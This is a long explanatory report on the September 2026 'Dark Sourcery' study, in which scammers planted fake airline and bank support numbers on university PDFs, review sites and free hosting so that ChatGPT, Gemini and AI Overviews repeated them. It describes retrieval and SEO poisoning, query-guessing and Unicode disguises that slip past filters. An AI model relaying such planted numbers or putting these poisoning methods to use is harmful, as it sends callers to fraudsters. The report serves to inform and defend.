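# How search engines and AI chatbots sent people to fake customer service call centers: the September 2026 "Dark Sourcery" findings

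## What is a fake customer service number, and how can an AI system come to give one out?

In September 2026, three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI-written summaries on Google's results page were giving out scammers' phone numbers as the customer service lines of airlines, travel platforms and banks. They named the campaign Dark Sourcery and, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), detected active attacks on 374 well-known brands. The fraud predates chatbots, and most of it works the same way without them.

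### The scam

A fake customer service number, or planted number, is a phone number that a scammer has put online under the name of a real company, such as Delta or Wells Fargo. Callers reach a fake call center, where people pose as the company's staff.

Most phone fraud starts with the scammer contacting the target. An unexpected robocall or text message gives the target at least some reason to wonder who is behind it. With a planted number, the victim places the call, so the usual advice to distrust strangers who call you doesn't help. Amy Nofziger, who directs fraud victim support at AARP, the American organization for older people, says in its *How to Steer Clear of Customer Service Scams* that people look up a customer service line when "something has usually gone wrong". ConsumerAffairs reports that travelers often search after a notice that their flight is late or canceled. The caller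 is in a hurry and expects to give a name, a booking number and perhaps a card number, because a real agent would need them too.

Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, describes one such call. Marcia Hannon was flying from Boston to Geneva in a group of six people in their seventies and eighties. Swiss International Air Lines had changed one of their flights, which left too little time to connect in Zurich. The phone number on the tickets no longer worked. The chat window on the airline's website showed 47 people ahead of her, and after more than an hour she had not moved up. So she searched Google, dialed the number it displayed, and reached a man immediately. He offered to change the tickets and refund the old ones if she signed a card authorization form, which came by email under the Swiss logo. She signed it. Moments later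 American Express notified her of a $4,500 charge from a digital marketplace that had nothing to do with the airline. (American Express had already flagged the charge as suspicious and did not approve it.)

A tired traveler would have noticed little odd about that call, except perhaps how quickly someone answered. The European Consumer Centre Germany, an EU-funded advice service, notes in *Fake airline hotlines* that real hotlines usually open with a recorded greeting and a menu. It also explains why the rest of the conversation is so convincing. The supposed agent asks for the caller's name and booking number, which are enough to open the booking on the airline's real website. The agent can then describe the caller's actual flights and offer real alternatives with exact times. Next, the agent asks for card details to cover a rebooking fee. An email follows with the new itinerary and a link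 to confirm it, but the scammers can charge the card whether or not the caller clicks. Some also persuade callers to install software that gives the scammers remote control of a phone or computer.

Some misleading phone lines stop short of outright theft. The call centers that Globes describes offer to carry out legitimate tasks but charge far more than the official price. Some of the complaints in Travel Weekly's *Searching for air?* concern accredited travel agencies whose customers thought they had called an airline. An investigator at ARC, the airline-owned company that accredits such agencies, told the magazine that ARC had withdrawn a "handful" of accreditations for misrepresentation within 24 months. "Fake customer service" can therefore mean anything from an agency that doesn't correct a caller's mistake to a gang that empties an account, and a caller who has paid too much for a real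 ticket may never find out which kind of operation they reached.

Scammers were planting numbers in search results well before AI answers existed. *By Hook or by Crook* (2017), a study of fake technical support lines, found 3,365 phone numbers and more than 9,000 web domains over eight months of searching the way a victim would. They appeared in ordinary results as well as in the ads beside them. *Recent trends in Social Engineering Scams* (2021) documents scammers buying Google ads that showed their own numbers to people looking for Expedia's. Graphika, a company that investigates online manipulation, found an AI-written search summary recommending a false support line to Apple Pay users. It had tracked that same number through near-identical scams since at least November 2016.

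### What the searcher sees

Suppose a passenger wants an airline's phone number. There are now three common ways to look it up.

The oldest is an ordinary web search. The search engine ranks the pages in its index that match the query and lists them, and ads may appear above them. Each entry has a title, the site's name or address, and a line or two of text. The passenger reads the number in an entry or on the page it links to. Position in the list matters so much that an industry has grown up around search engine optimization (SEO), which means shaping web pages so that search engines rank them higher. Nearly every company with a website does some of it. When scammers use the same techniques to raise fraudulent pages in the rankings, security people call it SEO poisoning, and it can work very well. Fodor's *This Airline Scam Is All Over Google Right Now* shows a search for "Air Canada flight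 change" in which half the results were impostors.

The other two routes lead to an AI answer instead of a list of links. A language model writes the answer, which appears in a chatbot or above search results.

On Google, the AI answer is usually an AI Overview, a summary shown above the ordinary results. TechTarget explains that it appears in a shaded box below any paid listings and combines material from several pages, whereas Google's older "featured snippets" quote a single page. The passenger sees a short text with the phone number, perhaps some advice on changing a booking, and links to supporting pages. Google decides when to show an AI Overview. Users cannot turn the feature off, though a "Web" filter on the results page leaves only links, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. Schwartz (2026), in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews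 for some queries*, reported in late August that longer AI Overviews were pushing the ordinary results further down the page.

An AI Overview depends on retrieval, the step in which an AI system searches the web and passes pieces of pages to the model before it answers. According to Google's guide for website owners, its ordinary ranking systems fetch relevant pages from the search index, and the AI system uses the information in those pages to write a response with links. The model can also generate several related searches and run them at the same time, which Google calls "query fan-out". For instance, a question about a canceled Lufthansa flight might lead to searches for the airline's rebooking rules and its phone line. The passenger doesn't type these extra searches or see their results as a list.

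The third route is a chatbot with web search. ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. When it uses an outside search provider, it typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries, and it may then send narrower ones after the first results come back. The passenger sees a conversational reply containing the number. The reply may include clickable citations and a "Sources" button that opens a list of the pages. If ChatGPT doesn't search, the reply is based on what the model learned in training, and the lack of citations may be the only visible sign of that.

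Generative engine optimization (GEO) means shaping web content so that AI answers draw on it or cite it. According to the security company Aurascape, whose study of planted numbers Gizmodo covered, the goal of SEO is to get a page high up in a list, while the goal of GEO is to "be the single piece of content that the AI assistant chooses". But Google tells website owners in its guide that ordinary SEO is still what counts, because its AI features use the same ranking systems as its search engine, and that many GEO "hacks" do nothing.

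The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Google is describing only its own product, and ChatGPT has its own ranking and search partners. If Google is right about its product, a scammer who has spent years learning to rank well for "Air Canada flight change" has already done much of the work of getting into an AI Overview.

### Invented, misfiled and planted numbers

An AI answer can contain a wrong phone number for three quite different reasons.

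A language model may invent the number. Language models write by producing likely continuations of text, and phone numbers have a predictable format, so a model with no page to copy from can produce a number that looks right but belongs to nobody, or to a stranger. Google said in *AI Overviews* in May 2024 that its summaries generally do not make things up in this way, because they show only information that top web results support.

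The model may also copy a genuine number that is out of date, or that a web page lists under the wrong name. Companies change their phone lines, and old pages stay up. This can happen without AI or bad intent, as when the airline's own ticket gave Hannon a dead number. An AI system that found that number on an old web page would have given her the same one.

The model may also copy a number that scammers have planted on a web page. In this case retrieval works as designed. It finds a page that matches the question, and the model accurately repeats the phone number given there. Aurascape got a fake Emirates reservations number this way from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Gizmodo noted that the model had reproduced what the search returned and that the scammers had not corrupted it.

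Only the planted number is an attack, because somebody put it online for people to call and somebody is waiting to answer. An invented number will most likely waste a few minutes of the caller's time, as will an outdated one unless its new owner is dishonest. Google's 2024 assurance therefore covers only part of the problem. Showing only what top web results support protects a system well against inventing numbers, but does nothing to stop it from repeating a number that a scammer has got into those results.

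It can be hard to tell from the outside which kind of error has occurred. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* described a Spanish engineer who received at least eight misdirected calls or messages in three months from people trying to reach pharmacies and shops. Gemini and ChatGPT had given them his private number. The story showed no sign of a scammer, and experts were still looking into the source of the error. The models might have made up a number that happened to be his, or an obscure web page might have listed it wrongly. To find out in such a case, someone has to trace the number back to a page or call it and hear who answers. A count of wrong numbers in AI answers therefore doesn't show how many are scams.

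### The clues that a single answer removes

Most advice on spotting a planted number assumes that people can see the search result or web page it appears in. In the Bend Bulletin's *Your searches on Google for airline customer service*, a columnist who found a fake JetBlue number in Google's results noticed an odd font and, below the number, a website that was not JetBlue's. The fake Ryanair site that ECC Germany reproduces had an address beginning with "dolphin-app". Nofziger advises AARP readers to slow down and look closely at web addresses. These clues are visible on the screen, though a stressed person may well miss them, as the columnist conceded.

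When an AI system writes an answer, it copies the number from a web page into its own sentence. The reader then sees the number without the rest of that page, in the same typeface and helpful tone as the surrounding text. In the Apple Pay case, the fake number appeared next to genuine guidance, which Graphika suggests may make users less likely to notice that they have left the brand's official channels.

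When a model condenses a list of search results into a single phone number, it also chooses for the searcher and hides the competing results. A list of ten links may show two or three different numbers for one airline, which warns the searcher that something is wrong and lets them pick the airline's own site. Lasker told Globes that people have learned to be wary of links in emails and texts, but that they take a number stated as fact by an AI system, with several sources behind it, as "entirely trustworthy". That is plausible, but it is a researcher's judgment and not a measurement. The same is true of Graphika's remark, and Graphika sells monitoring services to the banks it is warning.

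Some clues remain, because AI answers usually include links. *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that on October 15, 2026, Google announced more links within the text of AI Overviews and of AI Mode, its conversational search. But a link only helps callers who open it, and those who already have the number have little reason to. The web address doesn't always reveal the scam either. Couch-Friedman found scammers hiding their pages on the hacked websites of universities, charities and government bodies, whose names are more likely to reassure callers than alarm them.

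A model can also report that its sources disagree. When Gizmodo asked Perplexity for the Emirates number after Aurascape's findings came out, the reply mentioned "multiple conflicting" numbers online, many of them belonging to third-party agencies, and directed the reader to the airline's website instead of giving a number.

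## What did the Israeli researchers test, and what did they find?

Lasker, Simon and Haziz checked both the AI answers and the web pages they drew on, so they could tell planted phone numbers from invented or outdated ones. Their best-known result, the count of 374 brands, is harder to interpret than it seems.

### Who did the study

All three researchers served in classified Israeli intelligence units and now live in New York, according to mako's Hebrew news report of September 24, *סומכים על התשובות מה-AI?* (2026). The Russian-language Israeli site NEWSru.co.il described the method more fully the next morning in *Израильские специалисты выявили кампанию внедрения фальшивых контактных данных в ИИ-платформы* (2026). Globes reported in English on September 28 that the study had come out in the United States the week before.

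The study is on the website of a company, Vigilance Security. A later article from the same Russian-language site, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), links the name Dark Sourcery to a page in the company's research section. Security companies often publish research on threats they sell protection against, and Lasker's comment to the press ends on a slightly promotional note, with "the systemic gap we are working to close today". Globes quotes the remark and calls him a vulnerability researcher, but doesn't mention Vigilance.

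This doesn't make the findings wrong. Other people, including some with nothing to sell, had documented planted phone numbers for years. But a company in this position benefits from reporting a large figure, so it's worth checking what that figure includes.

### How the system marked an attack

The researchers focused on English queries. They built a system that checked answers from Gemini, ChatGPT and AI Overviews, along with the sources those answers relied on. According to NEWSru.co.il, the system marked a case as an attack when an answer contained a wrong contact detail, such as a phone number, web address or email address, from a source apparently created to spread disinformation.

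For example, suppose someone asks an AI how to change a Delta ticket, and the answer gives a phone number that isn't Delta's. If the number comes from a PDF that exists only to advertise a fake Delta helpline, the case counts as an attack. If none of the sources contains the number, the model may have made it up, and the case doesn't count. The Spanish engineer's private number wouldn't count either, unless it could be traced to a malicious page.

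Requiring a malicious source makes the count more conservative, but it probably excludes some real attacks. When a chatbot lists no sources, the researchers have nothing to examine, even if the phone number it gives originally came from a scammer.

The system could also mistake a genuine but obscure phone number for a false one. To judge a number, it has to compare it with the correct ones, and a large airline may have dozens, for different countries, baggage claims and frequent flyers. The rule would still clear the number if the system correctly recognized the page behind it as harmless.

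Reasonable people would disagree about some pages, such as those of accredited travel agencies whose customers think they have called an airline. Globes doesn't mention any hand-checked sample of the flagged cases, which would give readers some idea of how often the system got this wrong.

### What turned up

The named targets are mostly companies that people call in a hurry. NEWSru.co.il lists the airlines Delta, Lufthansa, United, Emirates, Qatar Airways and American Airlines, the travel platforms Airbnb and TripAdvisor, and the American banks Chase, Citi, Wells Fargo and Bank of America. The planted pages dealt with canceled flights, refunds, locked bank accounts and money transfers. Globes adds a more ordinary case, a search for a branch's opening hours.

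Besides false phone numbers, the AI answers contained false email addresses, login pages and software updates, which can cause harm without a call center. For example, a false login page collects the victim's password directly.

Globes illustrates its article with a screenshot captioned "Spoof Lufthansa call center". The caption doesn't identify the AI system or the question that led to the call center, so the screenshot is an example of the fraud but provides little evidence of how often it reaches people.

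NEWSru.co.il reports that the researchers found tens of thousands of malicious pages on sites as varied as Instagram, Medium, YouTube and the websites of universities and governments. Globes reports that thousands of new malicious posts appear every day. At 3,000 a day, for example, scammers would publish more than a million posts in a year, far more than the researchers found. Either the researchers' collection covers a short period or a small part of the total, or the daily rate describes a recent burst, or website owners delete most of the posts quickly. If deletion explains the gap, website owners are already doing a lot to fight the scam, but if the researchers collected only a small part, the problem is much larger than their page count.

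Dark Sourcery may not be a single operation. NEWSru.co.il calls it a large-scale campaign, while Globes describes hacker groups running automated "campaigns". Neither article cites evidence tying the 374 brands to one gang, such as phone numbers that recur under different company names or payments that end up in the same accounts, so it's safer to read the name as a label for a method that many scammers may share.

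The phrase "AI poisoning" in the Israeli coverage can also mislead, because it sounds like a break-in. NEWSru.co.il makes clear that, as with the fake Emirates number, nobody hacked the models.

### What the 374 brands have in common

News reports describe the headline figure of 374 brands in two ways. Globes reported that the researchers' system detected active attacks "targeting" 374 well-known brands. On its own, this might mean only that scammers had published pages under those names, whether or not any AI system repeated them. mako made a stronger claim in its subheading, that ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews showed false numbers, emails and links to customers of 374 brands. In the body of the article, mako used the weaker wording and described attacks against those customers.

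The detection rule supports the stronger reading, that each of the 374 brands had at least one AI answer containing a false detail. Globes and NEWSru.co.il's later article both attribute the count to the researchers' system, which marked an attack only when a false detail had appeared in an AI answer. This inference relies on journalists' summaries and assumes the researchers applied their rule throughout, but I think it is fairly safe if the summaries are accurate.

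Even so, it supports less than the subheading suggests. A single bad answer from one of the three systems would put a brand on the list. The checked answers came from tests, so they don't show that customers of 374 companies received false details. The rule also covers web and email addresses, so fewer than 374 brands may have had a planted phone number in an AI answer.

Language models' answers also change from one search to the next. NEWSru.co.il reports that the researchers stressed that in most cases the attack didn't recur every time they ran the same query. OpenAI closed their report, saying the findings were not reproducible. An intermittent attack is still a risk, since a caller needs only one wrong answer to reach a scammer, but it means that the number of affected brands depends heavily on how often the researchers asked.

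Suppose a team tests 400 brands, and an AI system gives a planted phone number in one out of 100 answers about each brand. If the team asks ten times per brand, the chance of seeing at least one planted number for a given brand is 1 − 0.99^10, or just under 10%, so the team should expect to list about 38 brands. If it asks 300 times per brand, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, and the expected list grows to about 380 brands, even though the AI system is equally unreliable in both cases.

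Interpreting the figure of 374 requires knowing how many brands the researchers tested and how many queries they ran for each, but Globes reports neither number. It also gives no failure rate for ChatGPT, Gemini or AI Overviews, and no count of victims. The figure is decent evidence that the problem extends well beyond a few airlines. But a Lufthansa passenger can't use it to judge how likely the next answer is to be wrong, or whether a chatbot is safer than Google's results page. The test also concentrated on English, so it doesn't show what happens when the passenger asks in German.

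### Do 92% of users accept AI answers without checking?

Globes opens its article by reporting that 92% of users accept AI-generated answers as fact without verifying them. mako instead reports that 92% don't verify the answers at all, and says the study cites Exploding Topics, a website that publishes research on consumer and technology trends, for the figure.

The survey behind the claim, Martin (2025) in *The AI Trust Gap*, doesn't support either version. In it, 7.71% of respondents said they "always" follow the links in Google's AI Overviews. The remaining 92% or so includes the 10.97% who usually follow them, as well as people who sometimes do. A little over 40% rarely or never do. It would be accurate to say that about 92% of respondents don't always click through from an AI Overview to its sources. The survey question didn't cover ChatGPT or Gemini.

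Link clicks are also a poor measure of whether people check a phone number. Someone who ignores the links and goes straight to the airline's own website has checked the number properly, but counts as a non-clicker. If they instead click a link to a scammer's PDF, they find the same false number there and may be reassured.

The wording in Globes has a bigger problem, because Martin also asked about trust, and most of the people whom the 92% figure makes look credulous said they had doubts. Only 8.5% of respondents always trust AI Overviews, while 61.17% sometimes trust them and 21.05% never do. (Subtracting the 8.5% leaves 91.5%, so it's easy to confuse the two questions.) People who always follow the links were far more likely to say they always trust the answers (62.82%) than people who never follow them (1.96%).

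The survey began with 1,115 American adults and dropped those who weren't aware of an increase in AI-generated content, which left 1,027, a reasonable size for an online survey. That filter removed some of the people who pay the least attention to AI, and they may well check less than the rest. The final group was also noticeably skewed, with 570 women and 392 men. Exploding Topics' *Data You Can Actually Cite* promises representative samples of American adults, with a margin of error and fielding dates for each study, but Martin's methodology note gives neither a margin nor dates. Exploding Topics belongs to Semrush, a marketing software company, and the article recommends Semrush's tools for tracking how AI systems mention a brand.

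In two other surveys, more people said they check AI answers. F-Secure (2026), which sells consumer security software, asked about chatbot answers in general. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covered AI-generated search answers in six countries.

| Survey | Behavior | Does so regularly | Rarely or never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Martin | Following links in AI Overviews | 18.7% (always or usually) | More than 40% |
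| F-Secure | Checking chatbot answers | 29.9% | 35.5% |
| Reuters Institute | Clicking through to the sources of AI search answers | About a third | 28% |

The questions and populations differ too much for an average to be meaningful, and people may exaggerate how careful they are. Still, none of the three comes close to showing that nine in ten users never check.

Lasker's worry is still valid despite the bad statistic, because a person who only "sometimes" trusts AI Overviews can still dial a number shown in one. None of these figures describes what people do when they need a phone number urgently. In the F-Secure survey, 89.5% of respondents said checking a chatbot's answer was fully or mostly their own responsibility, yet fewer than a third regularly did it. F-Secure's explanation is that checking takes effort, and people under time pressure tend to skip it even when they believe they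 should check.

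## How do scammers get false numbers onto websites that AI systems read?

Scammers mostly publish the false numbers on websites that belong to someone else, such as university sites and YouTube. These sites already have a good reputation with search engines, which a new website would lack.

### From search fraud to AI answers

Early technical support scammers made cold calls, claiming to work for a well-known technology company. By 2017, many instead put pages in search results and had victims call them. Some of the pages in *By Hook or by Crook* tried to scare visitors into calling, but many just looked professional and displayed a support number, much like today's fake airline hotlines. Scammers also posted their numbers on social media. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (2018) counted 43,552 posts on five social networks over six months that promoted only 41 phone numbers in total. All the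 numbers in its technical support campaign were toll-free, as a large company's would be.

*Dial One for Scam* (2016), which tracked technical support scams for 250 days, estimated that 69% of campaigns lasted less than 50 days. By contrast, the number that Graphika found in an AI-written summary for Apple Pay users dates back to 2016. The summary drew on PDFs that scammers had planted on 14 websites, including local government portals and university pages, probably after hacking them. The files repeated false numbers alongside phrases that people type into search engines, such as how to add money to Apple Pay without a debit card. Different sites also showed the same browser-tab icon, which didn't belong to any of them, so one group may well have planted the files. It's less clear whether that group has held the number since 2016, because phone numbers can change hands.

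Some of the people this campaign targeted were already fraud victims. They were trying to report a theft to Apple Pay, Venmo or Cash App, and their search led them to a second scammer.

ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (2025), an alert that the security company published on July 24 and graded "low" in criticality, traces a planted number from a web page into an AI answer. Its analysts searched Bing for a travel company's contact details, and one of the first results was a PDF with false details on a University of Michigan file-sharing drive. The drive held dozens of similar files from the previous 24 hours, using the names of companies in several industries. The analysts also found a false number in a file on a University of Texas website, and Google's AI-written results presented the same number as genuine. ZeroFox reports that it reproduced this with other numbers, websites and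 brands.

The pages can be very crude. *Engine Fault* (Woodard, 2025), an October investigation for the security company CYJAX, found fake support pages for 14 airlines on Cloudflare's free hosting service, all with the same phone number. Each airline had its own small site with a directory page and ten help pages, for a total of 154 pages. They had no design, just plain text full of phrases like "customer service", and the page for Singapore Airlines gave the number nine times. A traveler who opened it would probably have left, but software can easily extract the text.

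The evidence that any AI system repeated this number is thin. Woodard cites one Reddit user, who complained that Google's AI had given them this number for United Airlines. The user hung up because a person answered immediately, with no recorded menu.

Aurascape tested the AI answers and announced its results in December 2025. The fake Emirates number from Perplexity came up again when the researchers asked how to book a British Airways flight. One call center evidently posed as two competing airlines, just as Woodard's number was used for 14. Google's AI Overview gave several false Emirates numbers with step-by-step booking instructions. Gizmodo's account of the technical report uses Delta as an example of how scammers surround their number with every phrase a customer might search for.

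In other tests, the AI systems gave the airline's correct number but drew on pages that also contained scam numbers. Qi Deng, who led the research, called it "only a matter of time" before more of those sources affected the answers. That may be right, but these tests also show that an AI system can use a page containing a scam number and still give the correct one.

Aurascape said it believed it had found the first real-world campaign of this kind against airline customers. That claim is true only if read narrowly, because ZeroFox had published a description of much the same method more than four months earlier, with a travel company as its main example.

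### Who runs these operations

None of those investigations identifies the people who answer the phone. A shared icon or a repeated number links pages to each other, but not to a person or a company.

The best account of an operator comes from a case about ordinary search results. *BengalSEO Part 1*, by The DFIR Report, a group that investigates computer intrusions, began with a set of poisoned search results in March 2026. It attributes them "with high confidence" to a group in Rajasthan, India, that has been active since at least 2015, and names two IT companies as the main drivers of the activity. WeConnect Solutions runs a technical support call center in the city of Kota. Garage2Global, which has the same owners and works from the same building, advertises web development, SEO and digital marketing. The report says Garage2Global probably uses its staff to build scam pages alongside its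 legitimate projects.

Much of the evidence comes from GitHub, a platform where programmers store code and can publish simple websites for free. The investigators found 84 GitHub accounts that the group had used between January 2024 and March 2026. GitHub keeps a history of changes, which can include the email address of whoever made them, and for 17 of the accounts those addresses pointed to Garage2Global. The scam pages and the companies' legitimate websites also used the same visitor-tracking system. These links are much stronger evidence than a resemblance between pages, but the attribution is still one team's conclusion, not a court's finding.

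Much of BengalSEO's work resembles ordinary marketing, although Globes writes of "hacker groups". The group tracks how its pages perform and posts links to them in forums and blog comments, because search engines tend to rank a page higher when many others link to it. One page had 1,900 such links. Many of the group's pages also contain the codes that website owners use to sign up for Google's and Bing's webmaster tools. The DFIR Report thinks the group uses these tools to get pages indexed faster and to see when a search engine has flagged one as malicious.

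BengalSEO also writes malware. Its pages imitate support or activation pages for products such as tax software, antivirus programs, streaming services and gift cards, and most have one large button in the middle. Clicking it starts a series of checks that filter out automated visitors. Visitors who pass may get a malicious download or a page with a phone number to call. The rest get a harmless page that leads to the real company, so someone investigating a complaint may find nothing wrong.

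This design works well against people, but it doesn't look well suited to AI answers. If the phone number appears only after the button and the checks, an AI system that retrieves the first page has no number to copy. The airline pages that Woodard found have no button or checks, and they give the number in plain text nine times. BengalSEO therefore shows what kind of business can run a fake call center for a decade, but it isn't evidence about who planted the numbers in the AI answers. BengalSEO and the scammers in the Dark Sourcery study both used GitHub and Google Sites, but anyone can open an account on either.

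### Why each kind of website helps

Scammers want a page that is easy to publish, that search engines can easily find and rank well, and that stays online. No single kind of website is best for all of these, which helps explain why the same number often appears in several places.

Government and university websites have the best reputations. ZeroFox concluded that scammers chose them on purpose for this, and its list of affected addresses includes six at universities and one belonging to Pennsylvania's gaming control board. Nobody would look there for an airline's phone number, but the subject of the website seems to matter less than its standing. (How much weight AI systems give to that standing is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

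Scammers get onto these sites by hacking them or by using upload forms that are open to everyone, and the reports don't always separate the two. Graphika and Aurascape describe hacked websites. ZeroFox advises universities and government bodies to add logins or bot protection wherever the public can upload documents, which suggests that in some cases the scammers didn't need to hack anything. One of the addresses on ZeroFox's list, at Columbia's business school, begins with "forms". The difference matters to a university because fixing a security hole in WordPress doesn't stop scammers from using an open form.

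The PDF format also helps scammers. In *SEO Poisoning*, ZeroFox's plain-language version of the alert, Bullock notes that PDFs are easy for search engines to index but harder for website owners to monitor. A file in an upload folder may not appear in any menu, so the university's staff could go months without seeing it.

Scammers need only an account to post reviews and video descriptions, so they don't have to break into a site. Aurascape found them filling Yelp reviews and YouTube descriptions with airline names, customer service phrases and the same false numbers. The video itself hardly matters, because search engines and AI systems can read the text underneath. The Israeli researchers found the same on Vimeo. NEWSru.co.il also lists Tumblr, BuzzFeed, Apple Maps, fundraising and job sites, the Mental Health Foundation of New Zealand, the National Foundation for Cancer Research and LeetCode,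 where programmers practice for job interviews. These sites probably either let strangers add text or had been broken into.

Free hosting services let a scammer put a whole website on a well-known company's domain. The DFIR Report lists 21 services that BengalSEO used. Pages on a few of them, including GitHub's and Google's, appeared most often at the top of search results. The investigators attribute this partly to search engines treating those platforms as trustworthy. A scammer who loses one site can open another for free.

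Forum posts can carry links that raise another page in the rankings, as BengalSEO's did, or contain the false number themselves. ZeroFox found scammers copying text from their university PDFs into Goodreads, a site for book lovers, and posting long lists of links on Pastebin, where anyone can publish plain text. ZeroFox thinks they did this to get the material into search indexes. A short post may be enough to affect an AI answer directly. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* covers research in which 13 words of retrieved text from a site like Reddit or Quora could fairly consistently make AI agents produce spam or scam content.

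Accounts differ on whether prominent websites matter most. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) says the numbers are probably on a variety of low-profile sites. It quotes Lily Ray, an SEO specialist at the marketing agency Amsive, as saying that scammers "flood user-generated content sites and forums" with fake numbers. This is compatible with the university files, since in ZeroFox's case the same material was on both respected and minor domains at once. An AI system that retrieves several of these pages will get matching information from them.

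### Copies that outlive the original

A false number can stay online after the page it was planted on is deleted, because archives such as archive.org save copies of web pages at their own addresses. If a university removes a scammer's PDF from its server, any archived copy remains. Globes reports that such copies continue to supply AI systems with false data, and concludes that individual removals are futile.

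Calling deletion "futile" is probably too strong. Globes gives no example of an AI answer that relied on an archived page, and no estimate of how often it happens. An archived copy also sits outside the university's domain, so it may lose some of the reputation that made the original useful. But the problem is real, and it isn't limited to archives. The copies that scammers posted on Goodreads and Pastebin also remain after the university deletes its page. Anyone who wants to remove the number has to find every site that has it, and each site has a different owner.

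### Numbers in disguise

According to Globes, the scammers also put emojis and special characters into their phone numbers to get past filters, and AI systems could still read the numbers.

Computers store each character as a code assigned by a standard called Unicode. Unicode covers nearly all the world's writing systems, so many of its characters look alike. For example, the Latin letter A and the Greek capital alpha usually look identical on screen but have different codes. *Data interference* (2025), a study of how such characters distort collections of text, calls them homoglyphs and notes that they can disrupt hate speech detection software. Digits also have variants, including wide, circled and emoji versions.

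A review site might keep a list of known scam numbers and block any post that contains one. The simplest filter compares character codes, so if a scammer replaces a single ordinary digit with a variant, the number no longer matches and the post goes through. A person reading the review still recognizes the number.

A standard remedy is normalization, in which software converts variant characters to a common form before comparing them. This works for characters that Unicode defines as equivalent, but it doesn't define many look-alikes that way.

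A language model doesn't need an exact match. It has learned from huge amounts of text, including text with unusual characters, so it can often work out what a character stands for. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) aimed to create homework questions that AI systems would misread, but most popular models recognized many look-alikes and replaced them with the originals. They failed on others, including a version of the digit 7 that people can read quite easily. A scammer therefore needs look-alikes that the filter misses but the model can still read, which rules out some characters but apparently leaves enough.

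Using a language model as the filter would help, though not completely. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on harmful Chinese text, with and without disguised characters. When characters were disguised, the share of harmful content that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the models also wrongly flagged more harmless text. Detecting phone numbers is a different task, but the result suggests that disguises make this kind of filter less accurate, not useless.

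Email scammers were using a related trick in the same month as the Israeli study. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026), a Microsoft report, describes how invisible Unicode characters can disguise words from email filters. One campaign used the characters to split up financial terms, and it sent up to 2.37 million emails per weekday, according to The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026).

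A phone number with emojis in it looks odd on a web page and might put off a careful reader. But the model probably recognizes the digits and writes them out normally in its answer, in which case the caller never sees the emojis.

### What was new in September 2026

The 2025 reports had already described most of the techniques in the Dark Sourcery study. ZeroFox covered the government and university PDFs, the text phrased as customers' questions and the copies on other sites. Woodard covered the free hosting, and Aurascape covered the reviews and video descriptions. The Israeli researchers emphasize that scammers focus on stressful situations, which resembles Graphika's account of scammers who wait for fraud victims.

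The clearest additions are the character disguises and the archived copies, which ZeroFox's alert, Woodard's article and Aurascape's announcement don't mention. The disguises suggest that some website or search company was blocking at least some plain numbers, since scammers would otherwise have had little reason to disguise them. Globes doesn't identify whose filters they were avoiding.

The study also covered far more than Woodard's 14 airlines or Graphika's three payment services. The jump from the dozens of new files ZeroFox found in a day to the thousands of daily posts Globes reports doesn't necessarily mean that the scam grew rapidly. ZeroFox looked at a single university's drive, while the Israeli researchers used an automated system, so they would have found far more even if the scammers had published no more in 2026 than the year before.

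## Why does an AI answer present a planted number as the company's own?

After scammers put a false number online, an AI system still has to find the page, extract the passage with the number and use it instead of what the company itself publishes. According to NEWSru.co.il, the Israeli researchers say scammers use GEO, the AI counterpart of SEO, to make this happen.

Research on GEO began with legitimate websites. *GEO-Bench* (2026) recounts that in 2024 Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues tested whether edits such as adding statistics or quotations to a page would lead AI answers to use it more. They used 1,000 questions with five websites each and measured a page's visibility by the number of words it got in the answer. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) criticizes the design for covering only one task and too narrow a range of subjects.

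Security researchers have studied retrieval poisoning, which means adding false documents to the collection that a model searches. *PoisonedRAG* (Wei Zou and colleagues, 2025) showed that a few such documents could corrupt the answers. But a scammer's PDF has to get through an entire search system. *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the early poisoning experiments tested only parts of such a system, under carefully arranged conditions.

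Suppose an invented airline, Norvane Air, cancels a flight, and a passenger types "norvane cancelled my flight who do i call" into a chatbot. Norvane publishes its phone numbers on a contact page where visitors first choose a country and then a topic. A scammer has put a PDF with a false Norvane number on a university's website and copied the text to five other sites.

### From the question to a search query

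The system first decides whether to search. Chen and colleagues surveyed ten AI search products and tested nine, including ChatGPT, which ran no search for 75.8% of their test queries. Those queries were mostly unusual, combining terms for illegal goods with trending words. In about 31% of the skipped cases, ChatGPT refused on safety grounds, and in the rest it treated the query as a statement rather than a search. Neither is likely to protect the Norvane passenger, whose question is clear and harmless.

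Next, the system usually rewrites the question. Eight of the ten products clearly did this. The passenger's complaint might become "Norvane Air customer service phone number" and "Norvane Air canceled flight rebooking".

Rewriting queries makes traditional search spam less effective, because that spam often depends on exact phrases. When Chen and colleagues entered the rewritten queries into Google, 98.16% of them no longer brought up the spam page that the original query had found. But a scammer who can guess the rewritten query can put it on the page. This is easy for phone numbers, because there are only so many ways to ask for one, and rewriting turns many different questions into the same few queries.

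Chen and colleagues tested this kind of guessing, along with six other techniques, on 450 small websites of their own. Each site advertised a different invented brand of the same type of product. Fifty sites used each technique, 50 were plain and 50 used an older spam method. The team then asked AI search systems to recommend products, restricting the search to these sites. On Perplexity, sites stuffed with guesses at the rewritten queries made up about 20% of the test sites retrieved, compared with 7% for the plain ones. The ChatGPT and Gemini models refused to open any of the sites, so the experiment doesn't show how well the technique works on them.

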